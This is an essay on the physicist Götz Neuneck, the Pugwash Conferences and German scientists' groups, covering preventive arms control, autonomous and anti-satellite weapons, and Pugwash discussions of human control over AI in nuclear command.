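# Götz Neuneck, Pugwash and scientists' responsibility for military AI and new weapons

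## Pugwash, the German scientists' groups and Neuneck's place in them

Götz Neuneck is a German physicist and peace researcher who works on arms control and the military use of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. He chairs the Council of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists and policy experts from rival states look for ways to avoid war. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Neuneck also chairs the Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler (VDW), the Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of a 1950s dispute over nuclear weapons for the West German army. The founders of both bodies believed that scientists share responsibility for what others do with their discoveries. Neuneck works in that tradition and argues for preventive arms control, which means assessing a military technology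 during research and development and limiting it before any army deploys it.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Pugwash goes back to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, an appeal that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out to journalists in London on 9 July 1955. Russell had written most of it, and ten other scholars signed it, including Albert Einstein, days before he died that April. The signatories argued that a war with hydrogen bombs, which were then new, might end the human race. They thought banning the bomb would not be enough, because a promise made in peacetime would not hold once war broke out. Each side would start building hydrogen bombs for fear that the other would win with them. They concluded that governments had to give up war itself and settle their disputes peacefully. The manifesto ends with a plea to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

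In their first sentence, the signatories also called on fellow scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils" of weapons of mass destruction. Ulrich Bartosch, then chair of the VDW, explained why in a 2015 speech that appears in Bartosch, Neuneck and Wunderle's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (2017). He argued that scientists had made the bomb possible and knew what it could do, so they were obliged to come together across political differences and avert the danger.

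Klaus Gottstein, the VDW's delegate to Pugwash from 1975 to 1987, explains in the same volume that the manifesto differed from other appeals of the time because Russell followed it up. Six days after Russell's press conference, eighteen Nobel laureates issued the Mainau Declaration, which also warned of nuclear war, but they went no further than the warning. Russell looked for money and a venue for a meeting of scientists. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay if they met in his birthplace, the fishing village of Pugwash in Canada. Twenty-two people from ten countries came in July 1957. They discussed the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibility of scientists, and set up a committee to organise more such conferences. Ulrike Wunderle, in a chapter of Neuneck and Schaaf's *Zur Geschichte der Pugwash-Bewegung in Deutschland* (2007), traces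 the manifesto's lasting influence more to this follow-up than to its warm public reception.

According to Gottstein, Rotblat later described three aims for Pugwash. It should offer governments options for resolving crises and for disarmament. It should acquaint independent scientists with the details of a problem so that they can apply their expertise. And it should alert the public so that politicians who take necessary but unpopular steps find support. Egon Bahr, a minister under the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, said more bluntly at the 2015 event that "scientists warn against a danger and politicians must find an answer."

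### How a Pugwash meeting works

Pugwash meetings are a form of Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials of rival states hold unofficial talks alongside formal diplomacy. Pugwash has no formal membership. Under the charter that Pugwash (2026) adopted in April, scientists, scholars and policy specialists take part "in their personal capacities", so they do not speak for governments. Many of the meetings are small. In his annual report for the VDW, *Jahresbericht 2024 des Pugwash-Beauftragten der VDW*, Neuneck (2025) describes a workshop on nuclear arms control in Istanbul in April 2024 that brought together seventeen experts, including Americans, Russians, Chinese and Europeans. A workshop on European security the following month had twenty-two participants.

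In Gottstein's account of the Pugwash method, participants first had to understand their own government's position fully. Before a conference in Poland, Gottstein discussed German disarmament policy at the Ministry of Defence with General Altenburg, then the highest-ranking officer of the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces. At the meeting, participants explored how to make their government's position acceptable to the other side, or what compromise might replace it. Working groups wrote up their findings. Each side then went home and briefed its government, which could try out a suggestion through official channels without mentioning where it came from.

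The scientists conveyed the government's views as well as their own ideas. After the Pugwash conference at Ronneby in Sweden in 1967, Brandt, then foreign minister, invited three VDW members to discuss its results. He also asked Pugwash delegates to give their Eastern counterparts a more accurate picture of the German position on the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

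"Personal capacity" meant different things in East and West. Wunderle writes that Soviet scientists had little independence. They presented their government's positions and passed the other side's arguments up the hierarchy. The Americans were freer but had no guarantee that anyone in Washington would listen, so the organisers began recruiting the people who advised the president. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the early organisers, sent a questionnaire to leading American scientists, partly to collect ideas and partly to make the project known. At the end of 1958 the physicist Victor Weisskopf reported on Pugwash to James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser. Jerome Wiesner, who attended from 1958, later advised President Kennedy. The founders seem to have accepted the imbalance between the two sides because Moscow would at least read the reports of delegates who spoke for it.

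Confidentiality makes such talks possible. Pugwash workshops commonly follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. But outsiders can rarely trace an idea from a Pugwash meeting to a treaty, so it is hard to judge whether the talks have changed policy. Rotblat acknowledged another drawback in a speech to the 53rd Pugwash conference, which Neuneck and Schaaf quote. He conceded that critics had called Pugwash "an exclusive club", perhaps with reason, and urged it to work with other organisations to inform the public.

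The large conferences now combine open and closed sessions. For the Hiroshima conference in November 2025, Pugwash (2025) scheduled open sessions with survivors of the atomic bombing and closed ones on the Middle East, Europe and Northeast Asia. Those listed for the closed sessions included Ehud Olmert, a former prime minister of Israel, alongside Nasser Al-Kidwa, a former Palestinian foreign minister, and a former foreign minister of Ukraine alongside a Russian academic. They also included a serving deputy foreign minister of Iran, so the line between unofficial and official talks is not strict. Working groups met in parallel on three of the five days and reported in open session on the final day.

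Reading out a working group's report does not make it Pugwash policy. In the statement that followed, the Council "takes note of" the topics under discussion, which is weaker than endorsing a proposal, and refers readers to the groups' reports for concrete recommendations (Pugwash, 2025). Pugwash's officers can also approach governments directly. In December 2024 the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg, who was about to become Secretary General, led a delegation to the United States that met senior arms control officials at the State Department (Pugwash, 2024).

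### The Göttingen declaration and the VDW

West German scientists became involved in Pugwash through a dispute with their own government. In 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, were considering nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr. On 12 April eighteen leading nuclear researchers, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, publicly objected in a text drafted by the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They also declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. According to Wunderle, Weizsäcker had learned from the Mainau Declaration that a public warning achieves nothing by itself. Born had already declined an invitation from the chemist Fritz Haber to join the German work on chemical weapons and gas masks during the First World War, on the ground that without some limit everything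 would soon be permitted.

The Göttingen declaration led to the founding of the VDW in 1959, though accounts of who founded it differ. In an undated leaflet, the VDW credits physicists from among the Göttingen signatories. Gottstein credits other scientists, mainly physicists, who had not been invited to sign and who then persuaded Weizsäcker and Heisenberg to join them. In both accounts, its purpose was to work against the nuclear arms race and to take positions on the social responsibility of science. The founders took the Federation of American Scientists as one of their models, hence the name.

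Pugwash was part of the plan from early on. Weizsäcker had already attended the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in the spring of 1958, which lasted twelve days and produced nearly a thousand pages of papers and proceedings. National Pugwash groups were forming in several countries, and the VDW became West Germany's, although not all its members took part in Pugwash. German scientists could thus act on their responsibility by refusing to work on a weapon, as the Göttingen signatories had done, or by studying it and advising the people who decide about it, as the VDW and Pugwash have mostly done.

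Neuneck (2025) states in *Bericht des Pugwash Beauftragten 2023-2025* that the German Pugwash group and the VDW's study group on European security and peace are now the same group. It meets online every month and in person once a year. Seventeen members attended the March 2024 meeting in Berlin, including experts from Britain and the Netherlands.

### Neuneck's career and offices

Neuneck entered these circles as a young physicist. After completing a degree in Düsseldorf in 1984, he worked in Starnberg, near Munich, in the Max Planck Society working group of Weizsäcker and Horst Afheldt. Afheldt, another veteran of the German Pugwash circle, had briefed commanders of the Bundeswehr's academies on the results of the Ronneby conference in 1967. Neuneck took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Hamburg in 1985 and then joined the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH),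 also in Hamburg, under Egon Bahr. Pugwash's *Götz Neuneck* lists his later posts there as deputy director, until 2019, and head of a research group on arms control and disarmament. According to IFSH's *Prof. Dr. Götz Neuneck*, he is now a senior research fellow at the institute and leads projects on new technologies and the future of warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomy and networking.

In *Science Diplomacy and the work of physicists for Peace and disarmament*, the announcement of a lecture in Münster, Neuneck (2025) wrote that physicists had worked "as advisors, diplomats and advocates". Neuneck has been all three. The advisory work includes reports for the Bundestag (the German parliament), hearings and places on government delegations. Neuneck also sits for Germany in a working group of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which studies how inspectors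 could check that a state has dismantled its warheads.

Neuneck represents the German academies of science at the Amaldi conferences, another Track II forum. Neuneck also coordinates the Deep Cuts Commission, in which German, American and Russian experts work on the future of nuclear arms control. These posts give Neuneck a say in who meets and what they discuss, but no authority to negotiate. As the VDW's Pugwash delegate, a post Gottstein once held, Neuneck reports to the VDW on the international meetings and helps to run some of them.

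Neuneck's remaining posts offer him a public platform. Since 2001 he has been a speaker of the working group "Physics and Disarmament" in the German Physical Society (DPG), the professional body of the country's physicists. In November 2025 the DPG and its Japanese counterpart prepared a joint declaration on the dangers of nuclear armament. idw's *Informelles Online-Vorab-Briefing zur "Erklärung für die Zukunft" (JPS/DPG)* (2025) announced that Neuneck would brief the press beforehand.

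The VDW's leaflet lists Neuneck and Ulrike Beisiegel as co-chairs. In a letter to members in the VDW's *Newsletter 4/2024* (2024), Neuneck complained that governments make little use of scientific advice. He also restated the VDW's task of involving scientists in interdisciplinary work and showing politicians where knowledge or action is lacking.

Neuneck most likely became chair of the Pugwash Council at the turn of 2024 to 2025. The outgoing Council met in Vienna in September 2024 and, according to Pugwash's *Announcing Karen Hallberg as the next Secretary General* (2024), elected a new Council. It also chose Hallberg, its chair since August 2023, as Secretary General from 1 January 2025. In the interval, Pugwash's *Karen Hallberg* still described Hallberg as both Council chair and Secretary General elect. By 20 March 2025, Neuneck had told the VDW about becoming chair of the new Council.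 A draft resolution at the end of the Council's bylaws would keep earlier appointments valid until 31 December 2028, which fits a four-year term from January 2025. The Hiroshima programme of November 2025 and Pugwash's current leadership page both list Neuneck as chair. IFSH still lists Neuneck as a "member", but that entry is probably out of date.

Those bylaws, which Pugwash (2025) adopted that September, give the chair a limited role. The chair presides over the Council, convenes its annual meeting and can call an emergency session within 48 hours. The Secretary General runs the organisation and deals with governments. The chair can issue statements for Pugwash only jointly with the President and the Secretary General, as its officers. The Council has more than thirty members, among them Americans, Russians, Israelis and an Iranian, who sit as individuals and represent no country. The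 bylaws reserve Council statements for exceptional cases, and at least two thirds of all members must agree to issue one and then approve its text. Neuneck does not need this approval to publish an article under his own name.

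## Neuneck's case for limiting new weapons early

In *Die Rolle der Naturwissenschaft*, an essay for the German journal *PROKLA*, Neuneck (2002) describes natural science as a servant of two masters, the armed forces and the public. He traces its service to the armed forces mainly to the Second World War, when governments mobilised scientists on a new scale and got radar, the rocket, computerised cryptography and the atomic bomb. Governments concluded that they would need research on that scale in peacetime too. Neuneck quotes Victor Weisskopf, who recalled that the military then paid for almost any kind of physics, even work with no conceivable military use, because the war had shown how quickly physicists could switch to weapons.

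An arms race followed, and a chronology in the essay shows how briefly either side stayed ahead. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and the United States did so a year later. In 1970 the Americans deployed missiles that each carried several warheads, and by 1975 the Soviets had them too. Such warheads could overwhelm the American missile defence system Safeguard, which the United States ran for a few months in 1975 and dismantled in 1978. By 2002 the Soviet Union was gone, but Neuneck thought American planners were continuing the race alone. They assumed that future enemies would soon have the technology the United States already had, and took this as a reason to build the next generation of weapons.

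Neuneck, like Bartosch, thinks scientists have a duty to the public because of what they know. When nuclear weapons were new, for example, politicians could hardly judge the consequences. Neuneck also cites Joseph Rotblat's argument that discoveries now reach practical use so fast that the line between pure and applied research is disappearing. If so, researchers have less excuse for leaving the consequences to someone else. Neuneck therefore wants scientists to watch for harmful military developments and draw attention to them early, but he does not ask them to stop doing research. The essay closes with a passage from a German Physical Society memorandum that gives high priority to both free basic research and preventing great risks.

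Neuneck returned to this theme in a 2013 Pugwash video, *Götz Neuneck on how to cope with emerging technologies*, in which he said that information and communication technologies could bring a revolution unparalleled in human history. In a 2025 opinion piece for Physik Journal, he reminded physicists that members of their profession had made nuclear weapons possible, and described what even a regional nuclear war could do. If about five million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, the Earth would cool abruptly by about 1.8 °C, rainfall and sunlight would decrease by about eight per cent for at least five years, and harvests would fail. AI comes up only in his account of a Chicago meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts, which he attended and whose declaration called for more dialogue on AI. These texts make a general case for early warning and contain very little about military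 AI.

### How preventive arms control works

In the 2002 essay, Neuneck assigns scientists the groundwork for preventive arms control. They should follow developments in weapons technology and work out how states could limit it and verify the limits. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, explain the reasoning more fully, drawing in part on a volume that Neuneck edited with Reinhard Mutz in 2000. They start from the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes others feel threatened. Because better technology often decides wars, the dilemma applies to the quality of weapons as well as their number. Each state has reason to invest in the newest weapons, others follow, the weapons spread, and everyone ends up less secure. Advocates of preventive arms control want to keep this cycle from starting.

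Whether states will agree to that depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Dickow and colleagues model this with two games. The numbers below are one state's ranking, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state arms | 3 | 3 |
| Neither arms | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| Only the other state arms | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). But if both arm, each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual restraint. They can avoid this outcome if each responds in kind to the other's restraint or arming, and new weapons take so long to develop that there is usually time to respond. In deadlock, both sides prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, so they won't agree to a treaty until they change their minds.

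The assessment itself begins with a technical forecast: what physics and engineering allow, and what armed forces might do with the result. The assessors then test the technology against stated criteria. Neuneck and Christian Mölling published a dossier on methods and criteria in 2001. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, who has applied the method to nanotechnology, works with ten criteria in three groups:

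- For arms control and law, the technology should not endanger existing or planned treaties, breach the humanitarian law that governs conduct in war, or be of use for weapons of mass destruction.
- For stability, it should not destabilise the military situation, set off a technological arms race, or help weapons, materials or know-how to spread.
- For people and society, it should not endanger human beings, the environment and sustainable development, the development of social and political systems, or the infrastructure that a society depends on.

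The criteria carry no weights, so experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about the verdict.

If a technology does badly, the assessors look for a suitable limit and ask how each side could check that the other complies. Dickow and colleagues' main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union a small number of land-based interceptors at two sites each, and banned them from developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ones. A missile or radar counted as part of a defence system only if its owner had built, deployed or tested it for that purpose, so space programmes could go on using the same technology. States usually verify arms control treaties through inspections or with their own satellites. Both work less well for a technology still in the laboratory, because the same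 research often has civilian uses and foreign inspectors may look like spies.

Until the mid-1960s the two superpowers were deadlocked over missile defence. A network of American scientists and nuclear strategists then came to believe that good defences would make their own country less safe, because they would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate and so undermine deterrence. This view prevailed in Washington and, through exchanges between scientists, in Moscow. The Americans had the better defence technology and seemed to be giving up more. But they wanted to curb the heavy missiles the Soviet Union was building, and a parallel agreement on offensive missiles made the exchange more equal.

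These scientists did roughly what Neuneck asks of his colleagues, so the case is good evidence that scientists can play this role. It is weaker evidence for acting early, since both sides had already tested interceptors several times. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also did not last. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, once its government no longer believed in the treaty. Interceptors and radars are also large enough for satellites to photograph, whereas software cannot be observed this way.

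### The method applied to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Neuneck's research group in Hamburg published a working paper on these weapons in June 2014. Fabian Wegmann wrote it alone, and Neuneck appears in it only as the group's contact. States had just held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and had not agreed on how to define them.

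Wegmann (2014), in *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme*, therefore begins by separating automatic from autonomous systems. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, whereas an autonomous system can cope with an open and changing environment. The British defence ministry used a much stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that understand a situation as well as a human does. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no machine could do this or would soon be able to. He considers a weapon autonomous as soon as it alone is responsible for choosing the target and firing. The difference matters because, under the British definition, a state could field a weapon that picks its own targets and still truthfully deny that it was autonomous.

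Wegmann then rated existing weapons on four scales. The German system MANTIS shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and a human can still intervene before it fires. Human Rights Watch calls this a human "on the loop". But with such close-range defences the operator may have only half a second to object, so Wegmann regards the human as out of the loop in practice. He still classes MANTIS as automatic, because it carries out programmed reactions in a fairly simple setting. Such defences reach level 6 on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, at which a human has a limited time to veto the computer's action. A South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, normally waits for a human's approval, which is level 5. It also has an automatic mode in which it can fire without approval, and Wegmann puts that mode at probably level 7.

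The results varied a good deal between scales, but no weapon in service or development counted as fully autonomous on any of them. Wegmann cited estimates that full autonomy was one to two decades away. Drones have changed since then. In slides for a January 2025 talk in Wuppertal, Neuneck (2025) described the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia fires at Ukraine, as partly autonomous and noted its use in swarms.

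Autonomous weapons do worst on the criterion of humanitarian law. Wegmann pointed out that such a weapon would have to tell fighters from civilians, recognize anyone wounded or surrendering, and weigh likely civilian deaths against the military gain. It was quite unclear whether anyone could program this. It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. The commander could not have foreseen what the weapon would do, the programmer could not have predicted it with certainty, and the victims of a war are unlikely to sue a manufacturer in a foreign court. Wegmann wanted states to respond before the weapons were ready, for instance through preventive arms control, but did not propose a particular limit or a way to verify one.

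Neuneck returned to the subject as guest editor of *Chancen für neue nicht-nukleare Rüstungskontrolle* (2018), an issue of the journal Sicherheit und Frieden on non-nuclear arms control. In its article on autonomous weapons, *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen*, Christian Alwardt and Johanna Polle (2018) explain that these weapons attract armed forces because they could spare a country's own troops, react faster than people and operate without a constant radio link. The risks include an arms race, faster and more intense wars, and misuse by terrorists. On these points, the weapons also do poorly against the stability criteria.

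Verification is the hardest step. Conventional arms control has mostly set numerical limits for defined categories of weapon, which can work very well for weapons that are easy to count, such as tanks. In their editorial for Sicherheit und Frieden, Neuneck and Patricia Schneider recall that states destroyed more than 70,000 heavy weapons under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Alwardt and Polle note, however, that software is easy to copy, and that an update could make a partly autonomous weapon fully autonomous. An inspector could prove the change only by examining the source code, which no army will readily hand over. Civilian firms also develop much of the underlying technology, so a ban on components would affect them too. Alwardt and Polle conclude that states need to combine old instruments with new ones.

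Other contributors to the issue were more specific. Anne Dienelt examined the existing duty of states that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions to check whether new weapons comply with humanitarian law. These reviews could stop some weapons early, though she saw many obstacles to using them that way. Tobias Burgers and David Robinson argued that limits on cyberweapons would be desirable but would not work, and suggested research into AI systems that might help with control. Neuneck and Schneider summarise these proposals in the editorial without choosing between them.

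Dickow and colleagues were also sceptical about banning cyberweapons, because defenders need the same knowledge of security gaps that attackers use. They thought preventive arms control was feasible for robotic weapons, provided that the leading states learned more about how unrestrained competition would harm them. This sounds like the deadlock over missile defence, except that verification would be harder once the states had changed their minds.

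### Anti-satellite weapons

Neuneck's most concrete proposals are about space. He wrote the chapter on space weapons in Hegewisch's *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* (2026), a collection from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder wrote the chapter on AI, including its recommendations.

Almost 16,000 satellites, working and defunct, circle the Earth. Between 20 and 25 per cent serve military purposes, and operators may add as many as 100,000 satellites in the next decade. The United States, Russia, China and India have all carried out anti-satellite tests that left debris. According to a 2025 survey that Neuneck cites, these tests created 6,851 trackable pieces, of which 2,920 are still in orbit. Smaller pieces are far more numerous. When two communications satellites accidentally collided at 800 km in 2009, they broke into about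 100,000 pieces, of which the catalogue now lists only about 2,200. The figure for the tests must therefore greatly understate the danger. Neuneck warns that the amount of debris could grow fiftyfold by 2100, in part because climate change is thinning the upper atmosphere, so less debris falls back to Earth.

Debris endangers every satellite, but Neuneck worries most about the few that watch for missile launches. They can give the first sign of a nuclear attack, and both the United States and Russia have plans to launch missiles on such a warning. In the past these satellites made war less likely, because they lowered the risk that one side would misread the other. If a state lost them in a crisis, it might take the loss as the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Neuneck points out that Ukraine has already struck two Russian early-warning sites with conventional weapons.

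Missile defence makes this worse. An interceptor built to hit a warhead can also hit a satellite in low orbit, and more easily, because a satellite returns on a known path. In his chapter in Hegewisch, Neuneck is especially critical of Golden Dome, the planned American defence system, which would station interceptors in space. He argues that these could also reach early-warning and navigation satellites in much higher orbits, and that Russia and China would very likely respond with more anti-satellite weapons.

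He proposes several limits:

- States should conclude a legally binding ban on anti-satellite tests. The volume's foreword narrows this to kinetic tests, in which an interceptor physically strikes the target.
- The five recognised nuclear powers should exchange lists of the early-warning satellites on which deterrence depends, and agree on "keep-out zones" around strategically important satellites or promise not to attack them.
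- Every country with missile defences should declare that it is not using them against satellites.
- States should prohibit the deployment of interceptors in space.

The test ban looks like the easiest of these to verify. Neuneck notes that objects in orbit are fairly simple to track from the ground, and a successful kinetic test leaves debris that others can see. But the leading space powers have the best tracking equipment, so other countries would partly depend on them. The ban would also not cover jamming or cyberattacks. A declaration on missile defence is weaker, because the interceptors would still be able to hit satellites and a government could break its word within minutes. The declaration is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading an opponent. Neuneck thinks that rules of good behaviour will not be enough and that states will also need binding,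 verifiable commitments not to attack particular objects.

It is too late for early limits on kinetic anti-satellite weapons, since four countries have tested them. The ban on interceptors in space is strictly preventive because no one has deployed any. Russia and China proposed a broader treaty against placing weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Critics objected that it defined space weapons poorly, would be hard to verify and left out weapons fired from the ground. Neuneck accepts that the critics may have been right, but complains that Western governments offered hardly any serious proposals of their own.

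### The objection from European defence

This case assumes that it is reasonable to ask for restraint from the countries where scientists like Neuneck work. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a critic can answer that it is not, and that European scientists have a duty to use their skills for European defence. If Germany held back on autonomous drones while Russia improved its own, Germany would get the worst outcome in the table above. Early warnings from scientists in open societies might then slow weapons development only in the countries that listen to them.

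Neuneck comes closest to a reply in the Wuppertal slides. He accepts there that the European allies will build up their defences, and asks that plans for conventional strike weapons and missile defence always include arms control. He doubts that anyone has properly established how much Europe needs. He complains that Germany has had no real analysis of the threat, and calls the warnings that Russia may test or attack NATO within about five years very vague and contradictory. He also notes that NATO has more weapons than Russia in five categories, though he concedes that such a comparison is little help in predicting who would win.

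The limits Neuneck proposes would bind both sides, so he is not asking Europe to disarm alone, and the objection to them fails. It has more force against his timing, because an agreement needs a willing partner and Neuneck acknowledges that progress on nuclear arms control is linked to the war in Ukraine. In the meantime, he suggests talks between American, Russian and European experts below the top level. He does not explain what European governments should do about a new weapon if Russia is already using it and will not negotiate.

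## What Pugwash and the German groups have done about military AI

Neuneck has written little about military AI, but Pugwash and its national groups have held meetings on it since 2013. They started with autonomous weapons, and since 2025 Pugwash has concentrated on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and give the order to launch.

### Early work on autonomous weapons

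In March 2013 British Pugwash held a two-day workshop on military robotics at the University of Birmingham. Its *Report of a Workshop* (2013) traces the idea to John Finney, who had raised it at COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, where Pugwash has a seat. The participants discussed civilian robots, remotely controlled weapons and autonomous weapons. According to the report, they concluded that the industry was growing faster than anyone could work out how to use its products ethically, and that all three uses urgently needed more research. COMEST then took up robotics on Pugwash's initiative, and in September 2017 it adopted a report that also covers armed drones and autonomous weapons (British Pugwash, *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*).

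Pugwash also helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons. Jayantha Dhanapala, then President of Pugwash, joined the campaign's delegation to an expert meeting of the CCW. Pugwash's *Disruptive Technologies and Strategic Stability*, a list of such activities, names Neuneck as co-convener of a working group in Istanbul on disarmament, conflict resolution and new weapons technology, but does not connect him with the campaign.

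A working group at the Pugwash conference in Astana, Kazakhstan, in August 2017 was more definite, agreeing that "autonomous killing systems should be banned" (Harrington and Heilmann 2017, *Working Group 7 Report*). Its reasons included the problems of sparing civilians and assigning responsibility, which Wegmann had raised, and the risk that someone could hack such weapons. The group also wanted Pugwash to press the nuclear powers for measures that would give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. Neuneck was neither a convener nor a rapporteur of the group, and its call for a ban did not bind the Council.

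The subject came up again in Geneva in January 2020, at a workshop of more than twenty experts and diplomats that was mainly about cyberwarfare. According to Pugwash's *Geneva workshop on Cyber Security and Warfare* (2020), one participant argued that autonomous weapons would favour the attacker, make pre-emptive strikes normal, and make fighting too fast for people to stay involved. Others cautioned that non-experts were exaggerating what AI could do, a warning that looks less convincing now. Although Pugwash was a founding member of the campaign, none of the workshop's eight recommendations proposed a limit on autonomous weapons.

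### The 2025 webinar and the Chicago assembly

On 26 January 2025, Pugwash held a webinar on AI and nuclear weapons with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which have also won the Nobel Peace Prize. Pugwash's *Autonomous Armageddon* lists among the speakers Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture. It does not list Neuneck. Hallberg moderated the webinar, which was a public discussion rather than an attempt to agree on proposals.

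The Nobel laureates' assembly in Chicago that July produced proposals. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised it, and Pugwash was one of four hosts. The panels were off the record. One dealt with AI in nuclear command, but Neuneck reported to the VDW that he sat on the panel on space weapons and missile defence.

The declaration, which Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) reprints in full, has one paragraph on AI. Because AI is fallible, the signatories ask nuclear powers to "ensure meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and control, though they do not define meaningful control. They want leaders to have more time to judge whether their information is reliable and whether using force is wise. Because people are fallible too, they want at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.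 This rule would help more against one leader's bad judgement than against bad data, since both people would probably be relying on the same data. The signatories also call for more dialogue between states on the technology.

VDW's *Newsletter 3/2025* (2025) counts Neuneck, the VDW's chair, among the nuclear experts behind the declaration, which 129 laureates had signed by September 2025. He presumably supports the declaration's paragraph on AI in general terms, though nothing suggests that he wrote it.

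### The Hiroshima texts

The Pugwash conference in Hiroshima in November 2025 had 180 participants from 41 countries, according to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *63. Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. A plenary session on the last day covered "disruptive technologies", Pugwash's label for AI, cyber, space, quantum and similar technologies that can upset military stability. A professor from Hiroshima University chaired it. The programme (Pugwash 2025) lists Neuneck as chair of a different session, on nuclear reductions.

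Ibbotson and Bordin (2025), in *Working Group 6 Report*, write that the group discussed AI in more detail. Its members wanted to understand how different kinds of AI, from language models to data mining, feed into nuclear systems before they called for particular rules. They noted that many people want to keep a "human in the loop", and asked what this means in practice. They recommended defining human control separately for each level at which armed forces use AI. They also wanted senior policymakers to work more closely with the managers of technical programmes.

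The Council, which Neuneck chairs, issued two texts after the conference. Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) is a short appeal, mostly about nuclear disarmament. In it, the Council calls for "responsible management of emerging technologies" and asks scientists to "act decisively" on the destabilising risks of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, but does not specify what they should do.

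The Council's longer statement describes the dangers more fully. It warns that AI and other new technologies may leave leaders less time to decide and so raise the risk of accidental war, and that AI may help someone discover new and highly toxic molecules. The Council wants states and experts to reach common understandings of the military uses of AI, including nuclear ones, "before specific standards, regulations and control can be set". Among the broader political steps at the end, it calls for coordinated restraint, which it says would require "new norms and potentially treaties". The Council took the demand for common understandings before regulation almost word for word from the working group, but left out the group's proposal to define human control.

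Preventive arms control also begins with a technical assessment, so the Council's order of work fits Neuneck's method. But the Council names no use of AI that states should rule out in the meantime. It was firmer about missile defence and wants states to put new systems on hold. Neither text mentions autonomous weapons, although Pugwash had campaigned against them for years. The two-thirds rule may have made it hard for such a mixed Council to agree on more. Both texts are official positions of a body that Neuneck chairs, but his contribution to the passages on AI is not known.

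### The Rome workshop on AI and nuclear weapons

Pugwash returned to the question of human control at a one-day workshop in Rome on 13 July 2026. Twenty specialists in computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry discussed the general challenges of AI, its use in nuclear early warning and command, its use in checking compliance with arms control, and lessons for governing AI from the control of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) presents a range of views and is explicitly neither a consensus text nor Pugwash policy. It names no participants. Neuneck may well have been at the workshop, since he attended a larger meeting near Rome over the next three days, but this is a guess.

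According to the report, it is not enough for a person to approve what a machine recommends. Suppose an early-warning system combines data from satellites and radars, tells a commander that an attack has begun, and offers three possible responses and four minutes to choose. The commander has the final word. But the software has selected the evidence and drawn up the options, and the commander has little time to question either. For control to be meaningful, the people who decide must meet four conditions:

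- They understand the systems they use.
- They can challenge what the systems tell them.
- They have access to independent assessments.
- They have the authority and the time to reject a recommendation.

Time is probably the hardest of these to secure in a nuclear crisis. AI can process data faster than people can, but checking its results may take up the time saved. People also tend to trust automated assessments too much, a tendency known as automation bias. The report suggests that the greatest danger may arise when human and machine weaknesses combine. If officers already expect an attack, AI can reinforce that belief. Under pressure, they may not notice an error in a system too complex for them to follow, and whoever signs off on the result then has only nominal control.

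Private companies complicate matters further because the leading AI firms both build the technology and influence how governments understand threats and which limits seem realistic. The firms compete with one another, governments depend on their systems, and talk of an international race encourages everyone to deploy quickly. Yet the firms often know little about nuclear weapons, and governments know too little about how commercial AI works, so the participants welcomed having people from industry there.

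AI could also help arms control. Inspectors could use it to analyse satellite images, identify possible nuclear tests, combine information from many sources and keep better track of sensitive items as they change hands. It could supplement inspections where a state restricts access. But inspectors would need to know where the data came from and how uncertain the conclusions were, because a state might deliberately mislead the software. Better tools also cannot settle a dispute with a government that refuses to comply.

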